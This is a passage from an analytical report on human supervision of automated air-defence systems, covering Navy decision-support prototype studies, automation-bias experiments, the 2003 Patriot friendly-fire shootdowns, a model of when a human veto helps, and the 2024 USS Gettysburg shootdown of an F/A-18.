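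The results are statistically fragile. A t value of 2.16 barely passes the threshold of 2.13 for 16 independent pairs, but the pairs came from eight teams. If each team counted once, the threshold would be 2.36. The paper also makes roughly twenty comparisons, and about one of these would appear significant by chance. According to its abstract, there were significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, but the results section shows no overall difference in that category, although questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals did become less common.

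The larger doubt is whether the scores show that officers understood the situation better. The prototype listed urgent tracks and due actions, and the researchers scored teams on naming those tracks and taking those actions, so officers could have improved just by following the prompts. That would still be useful when the prompts are right, but Morrison and colleagues report no condition in which the software's assessment was wrong.

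More defensive action could also mean that officers had become better at telling attackers from harmless aircraft, or that they had lowered their threshold for acting. The researchers would have needed to count defensive actions against harmless aircraft to distinguish these explanations, but they report no such count. The unchanged number of warnings is mild evidence that the officers had not become more aggressive in general.

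The officers, who know the job, thought that the basis for assessment would help them avoid firing on friendly and neutral aircraft, but nobody measured whether it did. They also looked at the modules in the upper half of the screen more often, so they may not read the contrary evidence in a hurried engagement. The study could not measure what any single module contributed. It also could not separate the benefit of the new design from that of having another screen, because the prototype was added to the usual displays.

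Officers liked the first version, rating its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its usability at 4.16 out of 5. Schmorrow tested the second version by giving participants specific tasks, such as finding a numbered track on the map, judging whether an aircraft was close enough to fire at the ship, and reading the alert window. He had set targets of 90 per cent of tasks completed successfully and an average ease-of-use rating of at least "somewhat easy". The prototype missed both, but it met his satisfaction target, and every participant enjoyed using it.

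Those results suggest that an officer with only 11 seconds to decide might spend them working the controls. Practice would probably help, and Schmorrow was looking for faults to fix in a system still under development. Even so, people could not yet reliably operate the version with the better features.

A larger test was under way in 1999. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to compare eight six-person teams using the ordinary simulator with eight that had both the prototype display and special training. Only five teams, in a pilot study, used the display without the training. If the combined group did better, the comparison could not show how much of the gain came from the display. The researchers had also struggled to get their observers to agree on scores, so they had revised the scoring form and the observers'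 training.

### Which cues officers use

The first prototype's method of ranking threats was too simple for experienced officers, so researchers studied how officers do it themselves. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise several studies of Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. They identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. The six that carried most weight were, in order:

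1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF replies
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to an air route
6. its radar emissions

Participants seemed to begin by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a fighter, and then check whether the cues fitted. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants dropped this guess when data contradicted it. In about 36 per cent of cases with unexpected data, participants explained how the data could fit the guess. However, one surprising value among the top six cues was often enough to change their threat rating, so an officer could rate an aircraft as more threatening while still thinking of it as an airliner.

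The researchers turned these findings into an algorithm that rates each track from 1 to 7. It starts from a baseline for the presumed type of aircraft and adjusts the rating for each cue. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm checks the six main cues first and examines the others only if something unexpected turns up.

Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at r = 0.708 (p = 0.022). These figures imply about ten data points, presumably ten tracks. With that few points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.93, so the agreement could be slight or very close.

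Even if the algorithm closely agreed with officers, it could still be wrong, because it copies their judgement. Their most important cue is the aircraft's origin, and the airliner that Vincennes shot down had taken off from an airfield that fighters also used. Officers can easily follow software that weighs evidence as they do, but the similarity makes it a poor independent check on their decisions.

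Liebhaber and Feher proposed a threat window designed to show how each piece of data affects an aircraft's threat rating. The raw values are listed down the middle in order of importance. Bars on the left show how much each value raises the rating, and bars on the right show how much each lowers it. The overall rating appears only as high, medium or low, because officers felt a number would suggest more precision than the judgement has. The window also shows how the rating has changed and which track numbers the aircraft has had, so an officer could notice that two numbers belong to one aircraft.

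The familiar order helps officers read quickly, but it may also encourage them to stop after the first few cues. The bars are meant to counter this, since a long bar near the bottom should catch the eye. Liebhaber and Feher based the design on research and officers' comments, and they acknowledged that it still needed a usability study.

### Dimming clutter and recovering missed changes

In the Persian Gulf of the early 1990s, a crew could have 120 to 180 ordinary ships and aircraft on its screens at once. Hutchins and Kowalski planned to filter them out and display only contacts that might matter. This would leave a clean screen, but if the filter mistook an attacker for ordinary traffic, the supervisor would not see it.

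Dimming is a safer version of the same idea. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Manes and colleagues, 2004), 27 Navy participants defended a ship in a simulated, crowded airspace. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Participants responded to threatening aircraft about 25 per cent faster than with an ordinary display, and 25 of the 27 preferred the dimming. They also spot-checked dimmed aircraft, and their judgements of which aircraft were threatening hardly changed.

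This evidence is stronger than the prototype's evaluation because the sample was larger, the test isolated one feature, and participants responded faster without changing what they counted as a threat. How well dimming would work in a real attack depends on the algorithm. One that classed Iraqi jets as harmless, as Stark's crew did, would have dimmed the Mirage. If it also took account of heading, it would have brightened the symbol when the jet turned towards the ship, which might have caught someone's attention.

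Officers also miss changes because they look away. Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible change "change blindness", and it can occur even when a screen is uncrowded. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, participants using a naval combat display with only eight objects often needed two or more attempts to identify the one that had changed.

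*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, by St. John, Smallman and Manes, compared two tools for catching up after an interruption. One replayed the missed minutes at high speed. The other, CHEX, detected changes automatically and listed them in a table. The 35 participants, who monitored a simplified naval air-warfare simulation, recovered better with the list than with the replay. Someone watching a replay must again spot the important change among many moving symbols. With a list, an officer returning to the console can read that one aircraft has left its air route and another has switched on its fire-control radar.

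The benefit may not carry over to a busier job. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues gave participants several radar tasks at once, with the aim of protecting their own ship, and found that CHEX made them more vulnerable to error. This was probably because reading the list took attention away from the radar picture, though the different choice of tasks may also have mattered. A supervisor who has just returned to the console has good reason to read a list of changes, but one already handling four aircraft may do better without it, so designers could open the list after an absence and keep it closed otherwise.

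### From the laboratory to ships

All the tests took place in simulators. The 1996 evaluation used experienced officers and plausible scenarios, but the officers did not face real missiles, failing radar or the fourth hour of a watch. The prototype also changed between tests. The first version, which helped the eight teams, included the comparison module but had no map of its own. The second version added a map and dropped the module because officers had disliked it and had not used it as intended. Schmorrow's study found the second version hard to use, so the first version's gains may not apply to it.

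Schmorrow wrote in 1998 that the Navy planned a formal shipboard test for 1999. None of these studies describes the complete prototype in regular service. In 2002, Liebhaber and Feher still described a typical combat information centre as having more than 20 consoles and up to eight different interface formats. Air-defence teams kept their list of important contacts by hand, on a status board or on paper, a job the prototype's priority list was meant to take over.

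The programme's training had a clearer route to the fleet. Johnston and colleagues report that a separate programme refined one of the training methods for instructors aboard ships. In this method, teams review their own teamwork after an exercise. A ship can adopt a training method with a booklet and an instructor, but a new display has to be connected to the combat system and kept consistent with every other console in the room.

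## When supervisors accept the machine's wrong classification

In March and April 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles. Both crews were supervising the system and did roughly what the Army had trained them to do. The Navy's tests of its prototype display did not cover such misclassifications, but experiments elsewhere did. Together with the Patriot cases, those experiments give a rough idea of how much a human check helps.

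### How a human check fails

Suppose the system labels a returning friendly jet as a missile and proposes to fire at it, and the supervisor has a few seconds to object.

Automation bias means accepting the label without checking it against other evidence. Supervisors do this because the label is quick to read and usually right. Even a supervisor who sees contrary evidence may give it too little weight. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. Approving the shot at the jet would be an error of commission, because the supervisor follows wrong advice. Ignoring a real missile because the warning receiver gave no alert would be an error of omission.

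Complacency is a matter of attention, because a person with several jobs spends less time on the one the machine seems to be doing well. This is sensible up to a point, since checking a machine that is nearly always right mostly wastes effort. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the participants who missed them could have seen them but were attending to their other tasks.

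A supervisor who has lost situation awareness may look at the right track and still not understand it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) uses the standard definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator who plots and identifies aircraft by hand develops this awareness in the process. When software does that work, the operator may reach the decision without knowing which friendly jets are due back or by what route.

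These failures need different remedies. Showing contrary evidence beside the label may counter automation bias, and relieving the supervisor of other duties may counter complacency. Neither will help an officer who does not know the day's flying programme.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some also had a computer aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

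Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task closer to air defence in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people chose which friendly unit should fire at which enemy target. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended choices. Each was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Reliable help made decisions faster. At 80 per cent reliability, the aids' errors reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended a choice than when it only organised information. At 60 per cent, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. An air-defence computer should be wrong much less often than one time in five. The experiment did not test aids that reliable, but the gauge-watching results suggest people would check their advice even less.

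Imperfect automation can also impair professionals' performance. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid, but did significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. They tended to do worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that raised false alarms, though the difference was only marginal. Dixon and colleagues found the opposite pattern with students.

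Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed such findings and argued that time pressure makes the bias worse. People tend to ignore contradictory information, or not look for it, once they accept a computer's answer as correct. The claim about time pressure is plausible, but a later study complicates it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. In one experiment, the aid's advice came before the inspection, and the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter time reduced performance only for people without the aid. In most conditions, the person and the aid together still did worse than the aid alone.

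The order of presentation matters for a ship because designers can change it. A console could show the track's movements for a few seconds before revealing the computer's classification. Against the 850 m/s missile in the earlier example, this delay would use up a few of the 11 seconds available, so it only makes sense for slower contacts.

Knowledge of the technology also affects how people use advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an algorithm. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers,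 so the size of the effect may not carry over to a watch team. The pattern still suggests that short courses could encourage over-reliance if they teach operators what a system can do but not where it fails.

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, described earlier, found that people with more automation coped worse when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the expected trade-off. These trained crews knew their plant well, so they are more like a good watch team than students are. But a reactor crew normally has longer to work out what has gone wrong than a ship's crew under missile attack.

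In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A supervisor is therefore most likely to help when they know something the machine does not.

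### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot is the best-documented case on land of people supervising an air-defence system that was wrong. In 2003, two people in a van linked to a battalion headquarters controlled a battery's engagements. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The icon does not show how close the computer came to classifying the object as something else.

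The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on the 23rd, local time). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the jet began its descent, its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

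The crew made only a weak check. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, which the cockpit warnings may not have shown. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks on their screens.

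Hawley and CSET both describe the Patriot crews' behaviour as automation bias, but that explains only part of what happened to the Tornado. Automation bias means neglecting available evidence, and this crew had little of it. They could still have used knowledge of the enemy. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew could also have waited, and the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

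It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley put it at less than ten seconds. They may have counted from different moments. The crew might have been able to reach headquarters through the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds they would have had to rely on earlier decisions about codes, criteria and return routes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew.

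After this, commanders kept launchers on standby to get a second look before the system fired. That arrangement led to the mode error described earlier, in which an order on 2 April to ready the launchers resulted in the shootdown of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traced the original error to electromagnetic interference, which made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor's seeker detected the jet while searching for that missile.

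The U.S. Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes the events differently. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the others more credible, and the operators became "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version a person decided to fire, while in Hawley's the tactical director only meant to get ready. Hawley also says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missiles in flight, while a spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. These statements could both be true if senior officers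 later rejected the board's recommendation.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, so the same logic has many more opportunities to misclassify what it detects. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and came home convinced that it worked.

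An early warning appears in the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, which quotes a soldier who spent two hours in a hot chemical suit because radar had confused returning American B-52 bombers with Scuds. Later operational tests showed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that his 1992 paper on the dangers of automated air defence had predicted everything that happened. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some situation-awareness skills atrophy.

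Such trust was dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. With 60 firing units deployed, there were up to 2.5 million chances for a unit to see a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to fewer than one per million of those chances, but they make up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American units.

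The system looks almost perfect by the first figure but reckless by the second. The second kind of figure is the relevant one for a supervisor deciding whether to approve a shot, because the machine requests approval only when it has classified a target as an attacker. But this figure is based on only 11 engagements, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. It also excludes any wrong proposals that crews rejected.

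The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by suitable software, displays and training. The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot's engagements, chose a quicker remedy after the F/A-18 was lost. It barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that approval, so the rule protected aircraft largely by taking Patriot out of use. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much damage the rule would have allowed.

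### Does Navy practice work better?

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show how organisations shape automation bias. The two systems have similar modes, but the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and trained crews by rote. The Navy puts several qualified sailors on each identification and teaches them that the equipment may fail. In their view, the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people, and each approach led to a disaster, which for the Navy was the Vincennes shootdown.

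The contrast in training and staffing is real, but the Vincennes case fits it badly. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this. The ship's recorded data did show the climb, but Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian. The Chairman's endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation noted that recognising aircraft types was never an advertised ability of Aegis, so people had to decide whether the track was civilian. The crew misread a correct measurement rather than overruling a correct classification, so the case is poor evidence of a bias against automation.

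A 1991 Navy training manual that has been quoted as a sign of healthy scepticism tells officers that their IFF equipment may be faulty and that they should send friendly aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule makes a possible equipment fault a reason to fire, and a crew that followed it would have shot at the Tornado too. It is just as dangerous to believe wrongly that the ship's own IFF works, as the watch team on USS Gettysburg did in 2024.

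The Army and Navy also had different jobs. A Patriot battery in 2003 was mainly meant to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, while a cruiser in the Gulf spent most of its time classifying aircraft. The Army's heavier use of automation may therefore have reflected its targets as much as its culture. Separating these two explanations would require knowing how often each service's systems proposed wrong classifications under similar traffic, and how often operators vetoed proposals correctly and incorrectly. CSET's study does not include this data.

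*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation that covers both services. It attributes the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, among others, to the distance between the users and developers of military software. In one of its examples, a 1991 Patriot fault made the system track missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. If that account is right, teaching crews to be sceptical addresses only the last stage of the problem, because crews cannot allow for a fault that the developers have not told them about.

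The Army later added a fire coordination centre to the Patriot battalion, similar in concept to an Aegis ship's combat information centre, because two people in a van were no longer enough. In a test of the new centre with updated software, Hawley's team still saw frequent friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq. The test unit had not reached its training goals, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained centre could do, but it does show that more people and a wider picture are not enough by themselves to prevent these errors.

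### When a veto pays

The value of a supervisor who can only approve or stop the machine's proposals depends on four shares. Let q be the share of proposed engagements that are wrong, and c the share of those that the supervisor catches. Let w be the share of right engagements that the supervisor wrongly stops, and d the share of right ones that come too late because of the check. For every 100 proposals, the supervisor then

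prevents 100 × q × c false engagements, and

loses 100 × (1 − q) × (w + d) right ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the machine's recommendations to engage are wrong (q) and that the delay for review loses 1 per cent of the right engagements (d). For every 100 recommendations, a careful supervisor who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones (c) and rejects 2 per cent of the right ones (w) prevents 4 false engagements and loses 2.85 right ones. A poor supervisor who catches 20 per cent and rejects 4 per cent prevents 1 and loses 4.75.

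Now add the harm of each error, again writing F for a false engagement and M for a missed one. The check reduces total harm when

q × c × F > (1 − q) × (w + d) × M.

| Relative harm | Careful supervisor: harm prevented per 100 proposals | Careful supervisor helps if q exceeds | Poor supervisor: harm prevented per 100 proposals | Poor supervisor helps if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed engagement twice as harmful | −1.7 | 7.0% | −8.5 | 33% |
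| Equal harm | 1.15 | 3.6% | −3.75 | 20% |
| False engagement twice as harmful | 2.6 | 1.8% | −1.4 | 11% |

Harm is measured in false engagements, and a negative number means that the check makes things worse. Even the careful supervisor does harm in the first row, because 95 of the 100 proposals are correct and each correct one lost counts as two false engagements. The poor supervisor helps at this q only if a false engagement is at least 4.75 times as harmful as a missed one. That could be true on a quiet patrol among airliners, where a ship that loses one chance to shoot may still have other layers of defence, but it is unlikely in the middle of a raid.

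Students in the 1999 simulator experiment followed wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time, so c would be 35 per cent. With the careful supervisor's other values, supervision would then prevent 1.75 false engagements and lose 2.85 correct ones. A trained officer may do much better, but the example shows how quickly the benefit disappears as c falls.

Giving supervisors more time to check raises the share of wrong proposals they catch (c), but also the share of right engagements lost to delay (d). When 5 per cent of proposals are wrong (q), there are 19 right proposals for every wrong one. If the two errors do equal harm, each one-point rise in d is worthwhile only if c rises by more than 19 points. A supervisor who takes longer, raising c from 80 to 90 per cent and d from 1 to 6 per cent, prevents 4.5 false engagements and loses 7.6 right ones.

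The assumption of a careful supervisor is also demanding. To catch 80 per cent of wrong proposals while stopping only 2 per cent of right ones, the supervisor needs evidence that separates wrong proposals from right ones by about 2.9 standard deviations. In the earlier example, a team needed almost the full 60 s of watching to separate ordinary traffic from attackers that well. The supervisor must separate them equally well among tracks that have all just met the machine's criteria for an attacker.

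The calculation leaves out attackers that the machine never proposes to engage. If a supervisor spots some of those, as Michael Riley did with the Silkworm missile while aboard HMS Gloucester, that may justify having one even if the vetoes alone do not.

### Errors from the same data

Multiplying the machine's error rate by the supervisor's shows how often both will be wrong only if their errors are independent. They rarely are when the supervisor reads the machine's own data. If the machine misclassifies 1 harmless aircraft in 250 and a person misclassifies 1 in 100, they would both misclassify only about 1 in 25,000 if their errors were independent.

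Suppose that 10,000 harmless aircraft fly past, and that 100 of them have a dead transponder and happen to descend like a missile. The machine misclassifies 30 of those 100. A person looking at the same read-outs would misclassify half of the 100, and their errors would be independent of the machine's.

| Harmless aircraft | Number | Machine wrong | Person would be wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
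| Dead transponder and missile-like descent | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| All others | 9,900 | 10 | 50 | about 0.05 |
| Total | 10,000 | 40 | 100 | about 15 |

Multiplying the overall error rates, as above, predicted 0.4 joint errors in 10,000 aircraft, but the true number is about 15, nearly 40 times as many. The supervisor catches only 25 of the machine's 40 mistakes, or about 62 per cent, although a test on ordinary traffic would have suggested 99 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the machine's label does not influence how the supervisor judges the read-outs, so automation bias would lower the catch rate further. A realistic test of supervisors should therefore use the tracks that the machine gets wrong.

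Agreement between several crews can mislead in the same way. Suppose a battery is 50 times as likely to report a missile when the object is a missile as when it is a friendly aircraft. With 9 missiles among 41,000 sorties, one report raises the probability of a missile from 0.02 per cent to about 1 per cent. A second, independent report raises it to about 35 per cent, just above the one-in-three threshold for firing in the earlier example. But if one source of interference or one odd feature of the jet's flight produced both reports, the probability stays near 1 per cent. The crews in the F/A-18 case saw two batteries and a command centre agree, but they could not tell whether this was independent evidence or the same evidence repeated.

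A check is more useful when it draws on information the machine has not used. Robert Riggs, a television reporter quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, was in a Patriot command post where everyone was staring at the screens when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The technician's knowledge came from outside the room. A voice call to the air controllers or a list of expected returns can also provide an independent check, as long as it does not depend on the same radar track or IFF reply.

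The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, in which crews expect friendly aircraft. A corridor would still protect a jet whose transponder had failed, if the battery knew the route and the jet's crew kept to it. An enemy who discovers the route can use it too, so a ship that holds fire for everything in the corridor accepts some extra risk of failing to engage an attacker.

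## Stopping a mistaken engagement on USS Gettysburg in 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser destroyed one jet and narrowly missed the other. Someone on the carrier group's staff saw a sign of the mistake in the same minute as the first launch, but nobody prevented the second launch.

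The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

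### An air-defence ship outside the plan

Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. It had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two.

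On 21 December the group carried out its first strike on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg took no part in the planning, and members of its watch team did not understand when the strike would happen, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond. According to Air Force Times, the air wing's briefing on air defence had not reached every unit involved.

The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the strike group. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

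| Time (UTC) | Events |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The group launches its strike. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data link is down. |
| After the strike | The Houthis attack, and commanders reassign strike jets to defence. |
| Before 23:25 | The defending jets head back to the carrier. Gettysburg changes its watch and reduces its radar coverage while a helicopter lands. |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the first jet. The strike group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on a supposed missile. A voice call follows: "Stop shooting at us." |
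| 23:26 | Gettysburg has fired at the second jet. |
| Almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a halt. |

The times come from Air Force Times and are apparently all in UTC, which the Navy calls Zulu time. Yemen is three hours ahead, so the first launch was at 02:25 on 22 December there, which is why accounts give two dates. TWZ puts the event shortly before 2 a.m. local time, but 23:25 UTC is 25 minutes past the hour in any whole-hour time zone, so the time taken from the investigation is more reliable.

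### Why the jets looked like missiles

A returning jet had two automatic ways to show that it was friendly: answering an IFF query or broadcasting its position and identity over Link 16. Both were unreliable on Gettysburg. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, said these faults meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

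TWZ reports that sailors told investigators the IFF failed intermittently and in several ways. Old replies stayed on the screen, and encrypted Mode 5 replies did not appear. Some replies did not match the tracks on the network that pools radar data from several ships, and some tracks spiralled. Such faults are harder to notice than a blank screen because the display still shows replies.

The ship had been having these problems for weeks. Business Insider, republished by Ubiratã Online, reported that early in the deployment the Navy found significant degradation in the system Gettysburg used to work with other units, including in identification and weapons coordination. But the watch changed as the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

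Returning aircraft were also harder to track continuously than usual. The helicopter landing reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar until shortly before the launches, and the E-2D radar aircraft overhead had a radar fault. A jet could therefore have appeared suddenly. With the 20 m antenna of the earlier example, a jet at 500 m comes over the horizon at about 110 km and a sea-skimming missile at about 28 km. If a jet flew from 110 km to 28 km in a sector without full coverage, it might first appear at about the range where a crew expects to see a missile.

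The watch team also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, which may have mattered more than the IFF failure. For example, suppose that a crew knows jets are returning and, before checking IFF or the data link, gives an incoming track a 10 per cent chance of being a missile. Working IFF gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly jets, a working data link shows position reports from 95 per cent, and the two fail independently. Only 1 friendly jet in 1,000 then gives neither signal, while a missile never gives either. If a track gives neither, the probability that it is a missile therefore rises from 10 to 99 per cent.

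If the IFF draws replies from only 40 per cent of friendly jets and the data link shows no position reports, 60 per cent of friendly jets give no signal. The lack of a signal then raises the probability of a missile only to 16 per cent. The table also includes a crew that thinks all the jets have landed and so starts with a probability of 90 per cent.

| State of IFF and data link | Crew knows that jets are returning | Crew thinks all jets have landed |
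|---|---|---|
| Both working | 99% | 99.99% |
| IFF poor, position reports missing | 16% | 94% |

A crew that knew about the faults and the returning jets would put the probability of a threat well below the one-in-three threshold for firing used earlier. This crew would have to correct both beliefs to hold fire, because the probability would still be 94 per cent if it corrected only its belief about the equipment and 99 per cent if it corrected only its belief about the jets.

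The Aviationist also states that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, although the same article lists the IFF and radar malfunctions. The statement may refer to the missile or the aircraft, but it cannot apply to the ship's identification equipment, because the investigation's conclusion, quoted by TWZ, cites the IFF's deficient condition and a fault in the Link 16 position reports.

### Two missiles and three jets

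The first jet was a tanker that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its pilot saw the missile rise from Gettysburg and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then the missile turned towards him. He and his weapon systems officer ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

The second jet had taken fuel from the first shortly before. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. They sent several mayday calls, and the pilot used the afterburners to try to outrun it. He saw the missile's motor burn out and decided to wait a moment longer before ejecting. The missile passed one to two plane lengths behind, close enough to shake the aircraft.

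Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile. The Aviationist says it missed by 100 feet, which fits the crew's estimate, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long. The Washington Times writes that it "deactivated before impact", which might mean that someone on the ship disabled it. But the jet's crew told investigators they saw it explode in the water, and no account describes an order to abort it. Most likely, the missile ran out of speed and missed, and no one used a control to stop it.

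Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The published accounts do not explain why. A call to stop may have reached the crew in time, which would make this the only engagement that a warning prevented that night. The crew may equally have recognised the aircraft themselves.

### How the call to stop travelled

The lawyer on the strike group's staff was one of the first people to see that something was wrong. At 23:25 the lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly tracks, on a contact that had been labelled an enemy cruise missile. At least one screen in the group therefore showed the right identity at about the time the cruiser fired. But a staff lawyer does not control weapons and can stop an engagement only by persuading someone who does.

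The call "Stop shooting at us" then came over a voice circuit. Such a call is strong evidence that the target is friendly. Suppose a captain is 90 per cent sure that the target is a missile, and that such a call comes in time in 80 per cent of cases when the ship is shooting at a friendly crew, but in only 1 per cent of cases when the target is a real missile, because another ship has made the mistake. The call lowers the probability of a missile from 90 to about 10 per cent. For a captain who was 98 per cent sure, it lowers the probability to 38 per cent, which is still just above the threshold for firing. False confidence in the IFF can therefore lead a captain to dismiss a correct warning.

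The call, as quoted, also gave no track number. A ship engaging several objects would have to work out which one was "us" or stop firing at all of them.

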